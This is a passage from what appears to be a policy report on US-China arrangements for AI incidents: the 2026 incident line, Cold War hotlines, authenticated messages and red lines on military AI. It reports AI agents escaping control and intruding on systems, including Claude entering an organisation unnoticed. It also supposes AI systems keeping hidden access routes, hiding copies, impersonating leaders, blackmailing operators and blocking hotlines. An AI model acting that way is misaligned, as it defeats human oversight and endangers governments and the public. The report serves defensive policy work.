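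The second and larger IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The dialogue would have a coordinating group and several subgroups, with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. It would agree on definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set up the notification procedure, and review incidents afterwards. Unlike the voluntary channel, it would cover military AI, partly by adapting existing links between the two defence ministries. Godek and Elmgren take the maritime talks as evidence that such a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and is of practical use to both sides.

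The two designs fit together fairly well, and Elmgren is an author of both. The channel would carry the warning, and the governments would use the slower dialogue to decide beforehand what a warning should contain. If they could manage only one at first, the channel looks easier because it requires so little of them. But a civilian office would need some way to get a warning to the armed forces within minutes, since soldiers may be the ones deciding whether an attack is under way.

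Elmgren and Koh exclude attribution from the channel, and would send elsewhere any incident that is clearly the work of a hostile state. This protects the channel from becoming another place to trade accusations. But in the first hours, the victim doesn't know whether the incident is hostile, and the most useful message the other government could send is "these are our agents and nobody told them to do this." That is a claim about attribution, however technical the wording. The rules would have to let a government make such a statement about its own systems, even if they barred it from accusing the other.

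### The incident line in 2026

The incident line grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Preparations were slow. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China would need the next month to decide which ministries should attend, and that it preferred technical talks to political ones.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on Sunday, September 20. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an "incident line" for communications about AI safety incidents, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He said the two sides would discuss protocols later to agree on the leading dangers, and mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. China's commerce ministry said this first AI dialogue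 had taken place under the existing trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. So the talks began with economic officials in charge, rather than any of the hosts Elmgren and Koh had in mind.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents. The American version was similar in substance, but Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and announced that both countries would use this term for the technologies concerned. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but the two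 governments had not yet agreed which systems the channel would cover.

Some reports from the same days give the impression that nothing had happened, but they are compatible with an agreement to set up a channel. On Friday, September 25, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer still called creating communication channels a key challenge. He pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call. ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*, which carried these remarks, found no major breakthrough on AI safety. A day later, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, though it did report the channel. The presidents were endorsing a plan that Bessent and He had already agreed on in New York, and the channel still had to be built before anyone could use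 it.

Seven weeks later the line was still unfinished. In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" it. A week after the speech, EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the line, which incidents the two sides would have to report, or what either should do after an alert.

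In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each would need different people at the other end of the line. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, considers the line a step in the right direction but doubts that Beijing or Washington could currently assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The most serious gap may be that an alert creates no duties. After an American warning, China might block some network addresses, or put its cyber forces on alert in case the warning was a trick, and Washington would not know which to expect.

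It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. At a separate leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave November 27 as the date for the dialogue. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. As of December 5, neither government appears to have published an account of the session or announced a delay.

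On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to share alerts about serious incidents when they signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed. It could still help a little. If OpenAI alerts France to an escaped agent, the news may reach Beijing sooner than it would through Washington, though Beijing would hear it second-hand.

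### What happened with reactors, missiles and viruses

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Their September 1971 agreement on accidents required each to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. Another article required a side to report unexplained signs of danger, such as unidentified objects on its missile warning systems or signs of interference with them. An AI agreement could copy two features of these rules. An incident had to be reported if it created a risk of war, even if it had not yet hurt anyone, and the duty to report applied to a side that detected something it could not explain as well as to the side whose weapon was involved.

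The United States and the Soviet Union did not always tell each other about nuclear incidents, even though they had agreed to. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Washington did not tell Moscow about the false alarm, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter with some concern after the story came out. American lawyers could have argued that the agreement did not apply because the missiles did not exist. In October 1986, by contrast, Moscow told Washington within about a day that one of its missile submarines, K-219, had caught fire near Bermuda. Moscow could hardly have hidden the fire, because the submarine had surfaced in waters that the American navy watched closely.

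Moscow had been much slower that April, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. It announced the accident almost three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within months, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires a country to immediately notify any state that a radioactive release might affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each member must also name a contact point that is always available. The incident line still had no such contact point in November 2026.

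Even so, a release can go unexplained. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident. It could also argue that the convention didn't require a report, because the convention applies only to releases that could matter for another country's safety, and the amounts over Europe were harmless. If an AI agreement also based its reporting threshold on harm, a government that wanted to hide an incident could make the same argument.

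The rules for epidemics are more detailed. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, officials ask four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. Negotiators included this provision after SARS, which appeared in southern China in November 2002 but which Beijing did not report to the WHO until February 2003.

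The unofficial route helped when the next coronavirus came, but not enough. On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked the government for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, a day past the deadline. Four clear questions and a deadline had shortened the delay from months during SARS to days, but they had not made officials eager to report, and the WHO had no penalty to impose.

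An AI incident might be easier to hide than a nuclear accident or an epidemic. Fallout and sick travellers cross borders, but an AI can enter an organisation's systems without anyone there noticing, as Claude did in 2026. A government would therefore have less reason to fear that outsiders would expose the incident.

### Why governments keep quiet

A state that promptly reports an incident may be punished for it. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government reported it promptly. Within two days Britain, the United States and others had announced restrictions on travellers from southern Africa. Health ministers elsewhere would have learned that prompt reporting brings punishment. Notifying a rival of an AI incident could similarly give it grounds for sanctions, or at least a chance to embarrass the reporting state publicly.

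Companies have their own reasons to delay reporting an AI incident. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident and wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give laboratories a good reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to ask a lawyer before telling the government about one, and the lawyer may well advise them to wait. Officials may also hesitate if they expect their superiors to blame them. A notice can also describe a weakness that the other side could exploit before anyone has repaired it.

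Some of these reasons would be easy to weaken. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. Regulators could give laboratories similar credit for a prompt report, while still punishing recklessness and cover-ups. Washington and Beijing could promise not to publish each other's notices or use them as grounds for sanctions. The promise would be hard to enforce, but each would have a reason to keep it, because a government that exploited one notice might not receive another.

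Starting small would also help. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said the countries might begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. For instance, they could exchange reports of old incidents that are already public and see whether their engineers understand one another. There is some interest in this within China. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason sustained communication has become more vital. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Elmgren and Koh note, so its officials already have a domestic reason to collect reports.

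The threat of exposure may be the strongest incentive for a government to tell a rival about an AI incident. Outsiders exposed OpenAI's part in the RubyGems attack, for example. If outside researchers and victims regularly find the source of an incident within weeks, a government that keeps quiet will look worse when the facts emerge. More monitoring by independent groups would therefore make governments more likely to notify rivals, even without a treaty. It would help less with incidents inside secret military laboratories, which outsiders cannot observe.

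Both governments also have to accept that their domestic reporting systems will be patchy for some time. Elmgren and Koh argue that the governments should set up the channel anyway, because negotiations take long and the risks are growing quickly. That seems right, as long as nobody treats a lack of reports as proof that nothing has happened.

### How much a notice is worth

The earlier example of an attack on a power grid shows how much a notice could change a government's mind. After finding the pointless work, analysts had put the chance that a rogue AI was responsible, rather than the rival state, at 3 in 7, or about 43 percent. The rival now sends a notice saying that the agents came from one of its laboratories and that nobody ordered the attack.

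Suppose that the rival would send such a notice in 60 percent of the cases in which it was true. In the others, the laboratory hasn't noticed, or somebody decides to keep quiet. Suppose also that a state which really had attacked would send the same notice as a cover story 30 percent of the time. If $N$ stands for the notice and $E$ for the earlier evidence, and if the pointless work does not affect how likely a notice is in either case, then

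$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid E, N)}{P(\text{state} \mid E, N)} = \frac{P(N \mid \text{AI})}{P(N \mid \text{state})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI} \mid E)}{P(\text{state} \mid E)} = \frac{0.6}{0.3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{2}$$

Odds of 3 to 2 are a 60 percent chance. Of 700 attacks with this sort of pointless work, rogue AIs would carry out 300 and the state would carry out 400. The rogue AI attacks would lead to 180 true notices and the state's attacks would lead to 120 false ones, so 180 of the 300 notices, or 60 percent, would be true.

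The notice has made a rogue AI the more likely explanation, which might be enough to delay retaliation. But the probability is still well below the 90 percent that a cautious president might want before sharing secrets with the other side. If no notice came, the probability would instead fall from 43 to 30 percent, because a rogue AI would be responsible for 120 of the 400 attacks without a notice.

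The result depends heavily on the two rates, which are invented here and which no government could know precisely:

| Notice sent when true | Notice sent as a cover story | Chance of a rogue AI after a notice | Chance of a rogue AI after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 69% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 90% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 93% | 7% |

More honest reporting alone raises the probability that a notice is true only from 60 to 69 percent. Even if governments reported every true case, the figure would be no higher than 71 percent as long as attackers lied 30 percent of the time. Making lies rarer would raise it far more. More honest reporting could also be dangerous, because once both sides expect a notice in nine cases out of ten, a government that sends none looks guilty, even though its laboratory may not have found the problem yet. A president should therefore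 give silence very little weight in the first few days, and the accused government could help itself by telling its rival that it is searching its laboratories' records.

False notices would be rarer if sending one meant giving up an advantage. A state that has just broken into a power grid would not want to warn the victim before the victim notices, or hand over the network addresses and passwords its own hackers are using. An early notice that includes the means of stopping the attack is therefore much more credible than a denial made after the power has gone out. The victim can also test the notice at once by blocking those addresses and seeing whether the attack stops.

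A capable AI could spoil this test by keeping a second set of access routes that its developer doesn't know about. The attack would then continue after the victim had blocked every route on the list, and the rival's honest notice would look like a trick. The sender should therefore say which routes it has found and warn that others may remain. Both sides should also agree beforehand that if the attack continues after the listed routes are blocked, this does not prove the sender lied. An AI might also delay the notice by hiding from its developer until the victim has raised the alarm, which would make the notice much less credible even if the AI had forged nothing.

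## Hotlines: whether the call is answered and believed

A warning about an escaped AI does no good if the other government doesn't answer the call or its officials think the warning is fake. Governments keep hotlines, which are standing communication links for crises, so that urgent messages arrive quickly and from a known sender. A misaligned AI that could cut or imitate a hotline might keep two governments suspicious of each other even when one was telling the truth. Even without AI interference, calls from Washington to Beijing have often failed because the Chinese side chose not to answer.

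### Teleprinters and key tapes

During the Cold War, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by commercial telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on his way to the Western Union office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments wanted a faster channel, and in June 1963 they agreed on a direct link.

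The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was a text link, not a red telephone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, leaders speaking by telephone would have depended too much on rapid translation. The American end was in the Pentagon. Much of the annex to the agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts as *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), covers equipment. Each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters with a year's supply of spare parts, so that Moscow could write in Russian and Washington in English. A telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. Each government also prepared the key tapes for encoding its own messages and delivered them through the other's embassy.

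The link used one-time pads, which are random keys as long as the message and never used twice. Schneier, in *Matt Blaze on OTP Radio Stations*, calls them unbreakable in theory but impractical for most purposes, because someone has to deliver so much key material securely. Delivering the keys is manageable for a link that carries a few pages a year.

For almost four years, the American and Soviet governments exchanged little more than New Year's greetings and tests over the hotline. On June 5, 1967, war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, left Moscow at 7:47 in the morning, Washington time, and reached the Pentagon at 7:59. According to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a private website, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House when he learned that it ended at the Pentagon. The archival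 note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) shows that Johnson approved a reply at 8:47 and that Moscow had it at 8:59. The exchange took 72 minutes, but transmission accounted for only 14 of them. People spent the rest translating, talking and typing.

The exchanges became quicker with practice. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that Johnson received a later message 16 minutes after Moscow sent it, though the official translation took another 46 minutes. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on June 10, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Both leaders wanted to keep their countries out of the fighting.

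### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, list this among a long series of failures. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* puts the delay at 24 hours.

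The American and Chinese defence ministries got their own hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin hours after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

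The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings (Knickmeyer, 2023, *'It just rang'*). But if the matter was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back when their leaders were ready, and nothing happened.

The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) requires 48 hours' notice only for routine calls. In a crisis, either side may request a call without notice, but the other side has 24 hours to reply in writing and may refuse. If it agrees, the call should preferably be completed within 48 hours of the request. The whole mechanism is voluntary. These rules might suit a dispute over a ship, but an AI could do a great deal in a day while the two ministries arranged a call.

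### Why Beijing stays silent

Part of the explanation is organisational. Chinese generals may not speak to a foreign military in a crisis until the party leadership has approved what they will say, so an official who answers promptly may have nothing he is allowed to say. A junior official who talked to Americans on his own initiative could face charges of foreign influence. The defence ministry at the other end does not command the armed forces, as Jamestown Foundation's *Establishment of U.S.-China Military Hotline a Growing Possibility* pointed out before the link existed.

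China also leaves hotline calls unanswered deliberately. Freeman and McFarland report that many Chinese strategists see hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, because they think American ships and aircraft take more risks near China when Washington can call afterwards. Refusing a call expresses displeasure and leaves the other side worried. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," a former American official named Green says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Chinese writers on strategy also describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give up that opportunity.

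This is mostly an outside interpretation of Chinese motives, and one case counts against its more pessimistic versions. In autumn 2020, Beijing seriously feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the election. General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, reportedly saying, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Freeman and McFarland note that retired officers and scholars had already passed China's fears to the Pentagon through unofficial talks. Beijing took the call at a time when it feared an attack and wanted to know what Washington intended.

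An AI incident could lead to either kind of call. If American AI agents were loose in Chinese power stations, Beijing would have the same reason to listen as in 2020. If the victim were American and Washington called to ask whether China was responsible, the call would be more like the one about the balloon, and Chinese leaders might say nothing until they had agreed on a position. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its AI, Beijing would have to call first. There is little precedent for this, since Americans placed nearly all of the known calls.

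### Would more lines help?

Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum, writing for the Pacific Forum, argue that another hotline would only create false hope. They are right about another telephone between the same offices, because the officials answering it still could not speak. A text-only link might do better. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of one that would let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to anything, and the leadership could take its time to answer.

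In an interview published as *China* (Mishra, 2024), the nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao describes an existing space hotline that lets American operators warn their Chinese counterparts directly about an imminent satellite collision, without going through the foreign ministry. A link between AI engineers could work similarly. However, a warning about an AI break-in may raise the awkward question of whose AI it was, whereas a collision warning rarely accuses anyone.

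Specialists disagree about how often states should use a hotline. Chen, in *A Crisis in Communication*, would reserve it for true emergencies, so that a call always signals something grave. Elmgren and Koh, by contrast, recommend routine exchanges. Washington and Moscow combined the two approaches, with operators sending test messages around the clock and leaders rarely writing.

The US and Chinese militaries were still working on crisis communication in late 2026. Officers met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed "additional channels", according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China had announced in September that the two governments would speed up a memorandum on crisis communication, but Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* found that the announcement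 did not make clear what form any new mechanism would take. Such talks tend to go well between crises. The 1998 telephone link came out of negotiations after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996.

### The Lawfare proposal

In a June 2024 article for the national security site Lawfare, Ruhl called for an AI hotline, more than two years before the two governments announced their incident line. The hotline could be a new channel or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, and it would cover civilian and military systems. Ruhl modelled it on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The 1971 agreement also required warnings of some planned missile launches, and an AI version could similarly include notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

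Ruhl gives two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous craft malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the American military wants to tell the Chinese that the craft's behavior is unintended. In the other, China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced AI, which has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to prevent a catastrophe.

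The swarm scenario could be handled with little more than one believable sentence over a military hotline. It also resembles the 2020 case, because the Chinese navy would want to know whether it was under attack. The third-country scenario demands far more, because officials would have minutes to agree on what the AI was doing, decide whose networks to isolate and contact the third country's government. But neither Beijing nor Washington would have to admit a failure. The article does not cover the politically harder case, in which one of them has lost control of its own AI.

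Ruhl expects the proposal to be politically manageable but not easy, and admits that China has ignored hotlines in crises, but sees this as a reason to build the habit of using them. That is reasonable over several years, but the habit would have to form before a serious AI incident, whereas it formed after the Cuban missile crisis.

### What AI adds to the difficulty

A hotline has to be faster than people's decision to retaliate, and even an hour could be fast enough for that. It does not have to keep up with the AI, because engineers can start blocking an intruder without waiting for the president. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, an AI would have taken several hundred actions during the 72 minutes that Kosygin and Johnson needed for their first exchange.

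The people at either end may not understand the message. According to Zhao, incoming calls on the Chinese side first reach a telecommunications office in the leadership compound at Zhongnanhai, which decides where to forward them. A message about stolen credentials and copied weights might go to the army or the cyberspace regulator, or it might have no clear recipient. The incident line is supposed to solve this problem, but it would help to connect it to the leaders' link, so that a president's assurance that nobody ordered the attack arrives with a technical notice engineers can check.

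An AI might also control the networks that connect the two states, which is why some players in RAND's exercise wanted communications they could still trust. It could imitate people too. In 2025 an impostor used AI to mimic the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers on the messaging app Signal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists AI-generated audio and video among the new threats to crisis communications. A forged threat from the president could do more damage than no message at all, and the other side could no longer rely on recognising his voice.

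### How to authenticate a message

Suppose Washington wants to tell Beijing that runaway American AI agents are in the Chinese power grid and that nobody ordered them there. Months earlier, officials from both countries met in person to exchange secret keys, which each side keeps on equipment with no connection to ordinary networks. They met in person because an AI that intercepted the keys in transit could later impersonate either government.

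Encryption keeps the message secret, but secrecy alone does not stop someone from changing it. Imagine that the reply to "Did you order this?" is a single digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that the sender disguises it with a one-time pad by flipping it or leaving it alone according to a random key. An intruder who flips the disguised digit turns a no into a yes without ever learning the key. The sender therefore adds a tag, a short string that its device computes from the message $m$ and the shared key $k$:

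$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$$

MAC stands for message authentication code. Beijing's device recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. If the tag is 128 bits long, someone without the key has about one chance in $2^{128}$ of guessing it, or roughly one in 340 trillion trillion trillion.

An AI could still record a genuine message and resend it later. During a real attack, for example, it could replay last month's "This is only a test" with its valid tag. Beijing prevents this by sending a challenge, a fresh random number $r$ that Washington must include in its reply, so that the tag becomes $\mathrm{MAC}_k(r, m)$. A replayed message fails the check because its tag was computed with an earlier number.

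These measures protect the message even on a network that an AI controls, but an AI that cannot forge a warning may still block it. The two governments therefore need several routes that share as little equipment as possible, such as a cable, a satellite and a radio link. If an AI had an independent 30 percent chance of blocking each of three routes, it would block all three less than 3 percent of the time. A single piece of software shared by all three could raise that chance back to 30 percent.

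Finally, the operators have to test the link constantly. Daily tests quickly reveal failed routes and give staff practice with the keys. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) adds that constant encrypted traffic hides when somebody sends a crisis message. If the network were usually silent, an observer would know from a sudden burst that something was wrong.

### CATALINK

*Last Chance* is the first design report for CATALINK, a proposed hotline for all nine nuclear-armed states. The design combines most of these precautions. A leader or an official would type a message on a small computer called the Puck, which would encrypt it and pass it to a network named ROCCS. The network could use the internet, satellites, cables and several radio bands. If these failed, it could use relays on ships or balloons. The user would need a password and a physical security key. Operators would also have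 distress codes to warn that someone might have compromised the link.

The designers want the Puck to be simple enough for each government to inspect every line of code. Its core software would come with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and each state would build its own devices from parts it trusts. This suits governments that would not buy secure telephones from each other. The design should also leave a capable AI fewer flaws to exploit than an ordinary computer would, although a proof about software does not cover a tampered chip or a bribed operator.

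Even with someone waiting at the other end, a message would take about ten minutes to write, send, decrypt and read. To save time, the report suggests preparing translated messages in advance. CATALINK's designers had nuclear war in mind, so a sensible message to add would be "An AI system from our territory is acting without orders."

The CATALINK code that n2vi published in *hotline* is a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages, and its developers call it a long way from a finished product. Switzerland and Germany fund the work, but *The CATALINK Brief* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says the project needs the support of most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them. China may prefer private bilateral channels, which Zhao observes it uses for serious messages, while it uses multilateral forums for publicity. Two governments could also use CATALINK by themselves,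 however. Its developers would restrict it to heads of government and their official deputies, because uncertainty about who speaks for a country would ruin it, so engineers could not use it to talk to each other during an AI incident.

Washington and Beijing could exchange keys and set up a text link between two rooms, much as Washington and Moscow did in 1963. The technology already exists and the link would cost very little, so they don't need to wait for CATALINK.

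### Genuine messages and true ones

A key or tag can help show that a message came from the government named as its sender, but not that what the message says is true. On June 8, 1967, three days into the Middle East war, aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. The United States used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Moscow could be fairly sure that the message came from Washington, but it still had to judge whether the aircraft would attack anyone.

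Secretary of State Dean Rusk later told senators that Washington had thought at that moment Egypt was probably the attacker, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. The attacker was Israel. If Washington had sent Moscow its guess, the message would have been genuine and sincere but false. An escaped AI could cause the same kind of error by hiding some of its copies, so that a president honestly but wrongly reported that engineers had shut them all down.

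The invented numbers from the power grid example show how much authentication can contribute. There, a rival's notice that its own runaway agents were responsible raised the chance of a rogue AI from 43 to 60 percent, assuming that the rival really had sent it. Suppose instead that the link has no authentication, and that hoaxers would send a convincing fake half the time, whoever had attacked. At least one notice would then arrive in 80 percent of rogue AI attacks ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5$) and 65 percent of state attacks ($0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5$). The odds after a notice become

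$$\frac{0.80}{0.65} \times \frac{3}{4} \approx 0.92$$

which is a chance of about 48 percent. An unauthenticated notice is hardly worth having. Perfect authentication brings the figure back to 60 percent but no higher, because the doubt that remains is about whether the rival is lying or mistaken.

### Getting round the link

A capable AI would probably target the people and machines at each end of the hotline rather than its encryption. It could alter a draft on an official's ordinary computer before anyone typed the text into the secure device, or blackmail an operator into handing over the keys. Governments can make this harder by having two people read the final text on the secure device and by keeping AI systems out of the hotline rooms at both ends.

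It would be easier still for an AI to make genuine messages look doubtful. It could flood both capitals with fake calls from each other's leaders until neither government knew which calls to believe. This would also give a good excuse to a government that preferred not to answer. The Rubio case shows that such fakes don't require great intelligence. The two governments could agree beforehand to treat any crisis message from outside the authenticated link as unconfirmed, whatever the voice sounds like. If the link went down, an ambassador could still deliver a letter to the foreign ministry in person, which would be hard for an AI to imitate. But somebody in the ministry would have to receive the ambassador, and in 2001 the American ambassador could not get his call answered for 12 hours.

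## Shared limits on AI in nuclear and military decisions

Hotlines help after something has gone wrong, but governments can also agree beforehand on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that they all rule out. The United States and China have had a red line on nuclear weapons since 2024, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader one on military force. If both militaries kept to these limits, an escaped AI could not simply take over weapons that computers can fire without human approval, and would have to work through people. But each limit is only a sentence or two long, and neither government can check whether the other observes it.

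### One sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men agreed on a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same sentence with "Presidents" in place of "leaders". Both accounts add that military AI calls for prudence and responsibility.

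The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep to it and still let AI watch for incoming missiles, pick targets or advise the president to fire. The statement has no legal force, because the leaders signed nothing and each government published its own account. Neither account defines human control or provides for verification.

China was slow to agree. A reporter at the American briefing noted that Beijing had recently declined to join a similar commitment at a summit in Seoul. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the first formal AI talks between the two governments, in Geneva that May, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* suggests that China's official readout may reflect this reluctance, because it mentions the agreement last in the main text.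 This is weak evidence, since the ministry's longer overview lists the agreement among the meeting's "common understandings".

Jake Sullivan, who briefed reporters after the meeting, did not think anyone was about to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. In Sullivan (2024), *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, he described a longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on basically anything about nuclear weapons or AI. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump would honour the statement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

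### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

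The first half of this statement applies to any military decision and the second only to major actions. Taken literally, the first half would rule out weapons that navies have used for decades. The American Phalanx gun, for example, can detect an incoming missile and fire without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. The two presidents therefore probably meant the narrower version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out, however, that neither government has explained what counts as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because it would cover an officer who spends ten seconds approving each target on an AI's list.

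In the Chinese account, by contrast, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (English wording quoted in Rediff, 2026). Xinhua's Chinese readout attributes this remark to Xi rather than reporting it as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. It does report a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for stable relations, as well as a proposal by Trump to cooperate on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

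VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, though nothing in the Chinese text contradicts Bessent, and leaders often discuss more than their staff write down. In Lima, both governments had published the same sentence, so each could later quote the other, whereas after Shenzhen, Washington can quote only its own treasury secretary.

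Trump's own description was vaguer. He told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that, back at the White House, he promised "joint guardrails", again without details. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would be an obvious time to put something in writing.

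The American and Chinese militaries both have reasons to keep the wording loose. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the military have not passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies.

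### Britain, France and Russia

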